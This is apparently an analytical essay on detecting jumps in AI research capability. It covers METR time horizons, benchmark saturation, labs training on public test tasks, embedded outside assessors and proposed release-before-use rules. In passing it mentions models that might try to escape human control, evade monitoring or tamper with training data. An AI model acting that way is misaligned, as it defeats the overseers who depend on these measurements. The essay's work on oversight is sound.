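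A benchmark can saturate before the 19-month schedule above is complete. CORE-Bench, for example, tests whether a model can reproduce the results of a published paper from its code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems went from succeeding about 20% of the time in 2024 to saturating the benchmark fifteen months later.

METR's time horizon has the same problem. In March 2026 Cotra reported a 95% interval for Opus 4.6 of 5.3 to 66 hours, a range equal to more than 14 months of progress at the recent rate. The method of analysis also matters near the test's upper limit. When METR replaced Opus 4.6's few failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes, its time horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Without failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve was steeper and crossed the 50% mark at a shorter task length. The drop is equal to almost two months of progress.

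METR updated its tests in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, describes tasks far longer than the old ones and some that require judgment. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

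These tasks leave plenty of headroom, but they are poorly suited to showing when a capability changed. METR's grades for test design went from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year. A model that improves a little every month will seem to jump when it crosses from one grade to the next. According to Newsroom America, METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. A monthly schedule may therefore work worst for the most important claims about research ability.

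Even a test with headroom may have uneven units. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming a fixed relation between human time and difficulty for AI. Difficulty barely rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose steadily elsewhere. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. A lab improving at a constant rate would have seemed to jump as its models' horizons rose from two to 30 minutes.

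Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units the way a thermometer does, so the size of a jump can depend on the measure. Converting the jump into months of past progress doesn't help if the scale is stretched only for the newest models. An analyst should therefore look for the same jump on at least two tests with different kinds of tasks.

Monthly progress can also be smaller than the measurement error. At one doubling every four months, METR's time horizon grows by about 19% a month. If the true figure can be half or twice the estimate, the error equals about two months of progress, and the formula gives ten snapshots on each side, instead of seven, to detect a doubling of the rate. Models share part of this error, which would lower that number.

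Finally, a lab may train for the test. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR had only six tasks of two to four hours when it tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and that most came from hacking contests. The task descriptions are public, so a lab could raise a model's time horizon by training it on similar contests. The gain would appear in every later snapshot, as a real jump would.

Comparing a model's results on public and private tasks can raise a suspicion that it was tuned to the public ones, but can't prove it. When METR left out the roughly 15% of its tasks that are public, most models' time horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 12 hours to just over seven, a drop equal to about three months of progress. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate because the model seems to be especially good at the kind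 of optimization those tasks involve.

### What labs and governments have offered

Outside assessors working inside the labs come closest to what the schedule requires. METR had been working toward this since at least 2025, when its *Progress Report* set out its aim of assessing risk across the industry. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a plan to embed evaluators from several organizations, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. In October, six METR staff received access much like an employee's, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. They publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

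An assessor with this access could confirm when staff got each model and whether the lab had abandoned any models. Those facts reveal little to rivals, but outsiders could use them to correct the dates on a trend. Capability data are more sensitive, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment show.

Publishing late would lose less information than redacting. A lab could deposit its scores with an assessor every month, and the assessor could publish them six months later. Because the deposits would be dated, the lab could not decide afterwards which models to leave out. The public would learn whether the rate had doubled about 13 months after an event (seven months for the snapshots and six for the delay), but the assessor could warn a government sooner.

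Cotra doubts that auditing is the right starting point. Companies don't make standardized claims about risk that an auditor could check, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. This objection is weaker for capability jumps, because an auditor can check a date and rerun a test.

Anthropic's three September measures would be more useful for explaining a jump than for dating one. If the company published a monthly breakdown of how it uses its computing power, outsiders could see whether an unusually large training run preceded a strong model. Its figures for how much research AI performs could show whether automation rose before the rate of progress did. But Anthropic presented the figures as a snapshot, which can't show a change over time.

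*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader set of measures, including the number of researchers, how they spend their time, and how companies split research spending between people and computing. Dated headcounts would help test whether hiring caused the speed-up at Anthropic in late 2025. The paper also recommends that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly as totals for the whole industry. Totals would protect commercial secrets but hide jumps, because if one of five equal labs jumps ahead by five months, the average moves by only one month.

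Some of these measures depend on staff surveys, which are weak evidence about timing. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, it criticized the staff survey for its small sample, wording and coarse answer options. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative answer. METR recommended larger surveys and other evidence that would give earlier signs of progress.

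Loss curves take less work to produce than any of this, because training generates the numbers anyway. The published curves have one point per model, but a lab could release a denser record without running extra tests. OpenAI's curve does not capture the gains from reinforcement learning. It also rests on a small amount of held-out text, as the company admits, which makes small changes hard to trust.

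Using loss as a limit would make it a worse measure. Pachocki proposed that labs agree not to go below certain levels of loss until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed sharing data but warned against relying on loss alone. According to oaoage, one of Kaplan's objections is that a limit would push labs toward reinforcement learning, which loss doesn't measure, so the loss curve would flatten while capability kept rising. Anthropic prefers a combination of measures covering general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and the speed-up of AI research, and says it will share data with OpenAI and others.

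Government commitments so far cover timing in less detail. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has pointed out that labs agreed to establish safety standards and best practices under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. Reuters reported on December 3 that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, with minimum standards for internal controls due by January 31, 2027. If those standards required a dated list of internal models, auditors could supply the facts that outsiders lack most, but companies could still withhold the models' scores.

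Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that several recent state laws require companies to describe their safety practices publicly, but argues that transparency alone is no longer enough. These descriptions can tell outsiders how a lab tests its models without telling them when a model improved.

### Releasing a model before using it

Patel and Brinton would both make labs release their models before using them for research. Patel builds on a suggestion by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that labs wait, initially 60 to 90 days, before using a new model to help build a stronger one. Patel would also require that the public have had the model for at least 90 days. Brinton would set no fixed wait but would limit labs to publicly released models for their internal research.

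Either rule would give outsiders earlier access to the models that labs use in research. Brinton's rule would cut the release lag to zero, and Patel's would give the public access to a model 90 days before the lab could use it. If Patel's rule had applied to Mythos, and Anthropic had still released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, the company could not have used the model to build its successor until September 7, so outsiders would have had three months to test it first.

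Three months is long enough to measure one model's capability level precisely, so outsiders could spot a five-month jump before the lab built on it. They couldn't tell whether the rate of progress had changed without measuring later models. The rules would also let the lab choose its release dates, and models it abandoned or kept for other purposes would go unrecorded.

Regulators would also have to define what counts as a new model. Judging by the pairs that dprkay found, two checkpoints of the same model can differ by more than a month of progress at Anthropic's old rate. If a lab could keep training a released model and call the result the same model, it could keep a more capable model than the public has without breaking the rule.

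The main objection is that some models may be too dangerous to release. A determined user might keep trying prompts until a model helped with a biological weapon. Patel replies that if a lab can't trust its safeguards with the public, it should trust them even less when the model is building its own successor, and that the problems a lab must solve before a release are a subset of those it must solve before such research. This is persuasive for monitoring, since a lab that can't catch a model helping to make a weapon will struggle to catch one that tampers with training data. The reply is less persuasive for misuse, because a lab can choose and supervise its own staff and so may be ready to use a model internally long before it can stop every malicious stranger. Patel's rule would delay internal use in that case, but Patel regards slowing the labs' self-improvement as a benefit.

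The security objection is that a release could also help rivals and hostile states speed up their own research. Brinton thinks the United States could keep its lead over China under the rule. Patel suggests that public models could refuse to do frontier AI research, at least while the lab itself has to wait. That would protect the lab's lead, but outsiders could then test only the public model's mathematics and programming, not the research ability that would drive an acceleration, because any test of that ability would count refusals as failures. To measure it, assessors would need to test the unrestricted version on the same monthly calendar.
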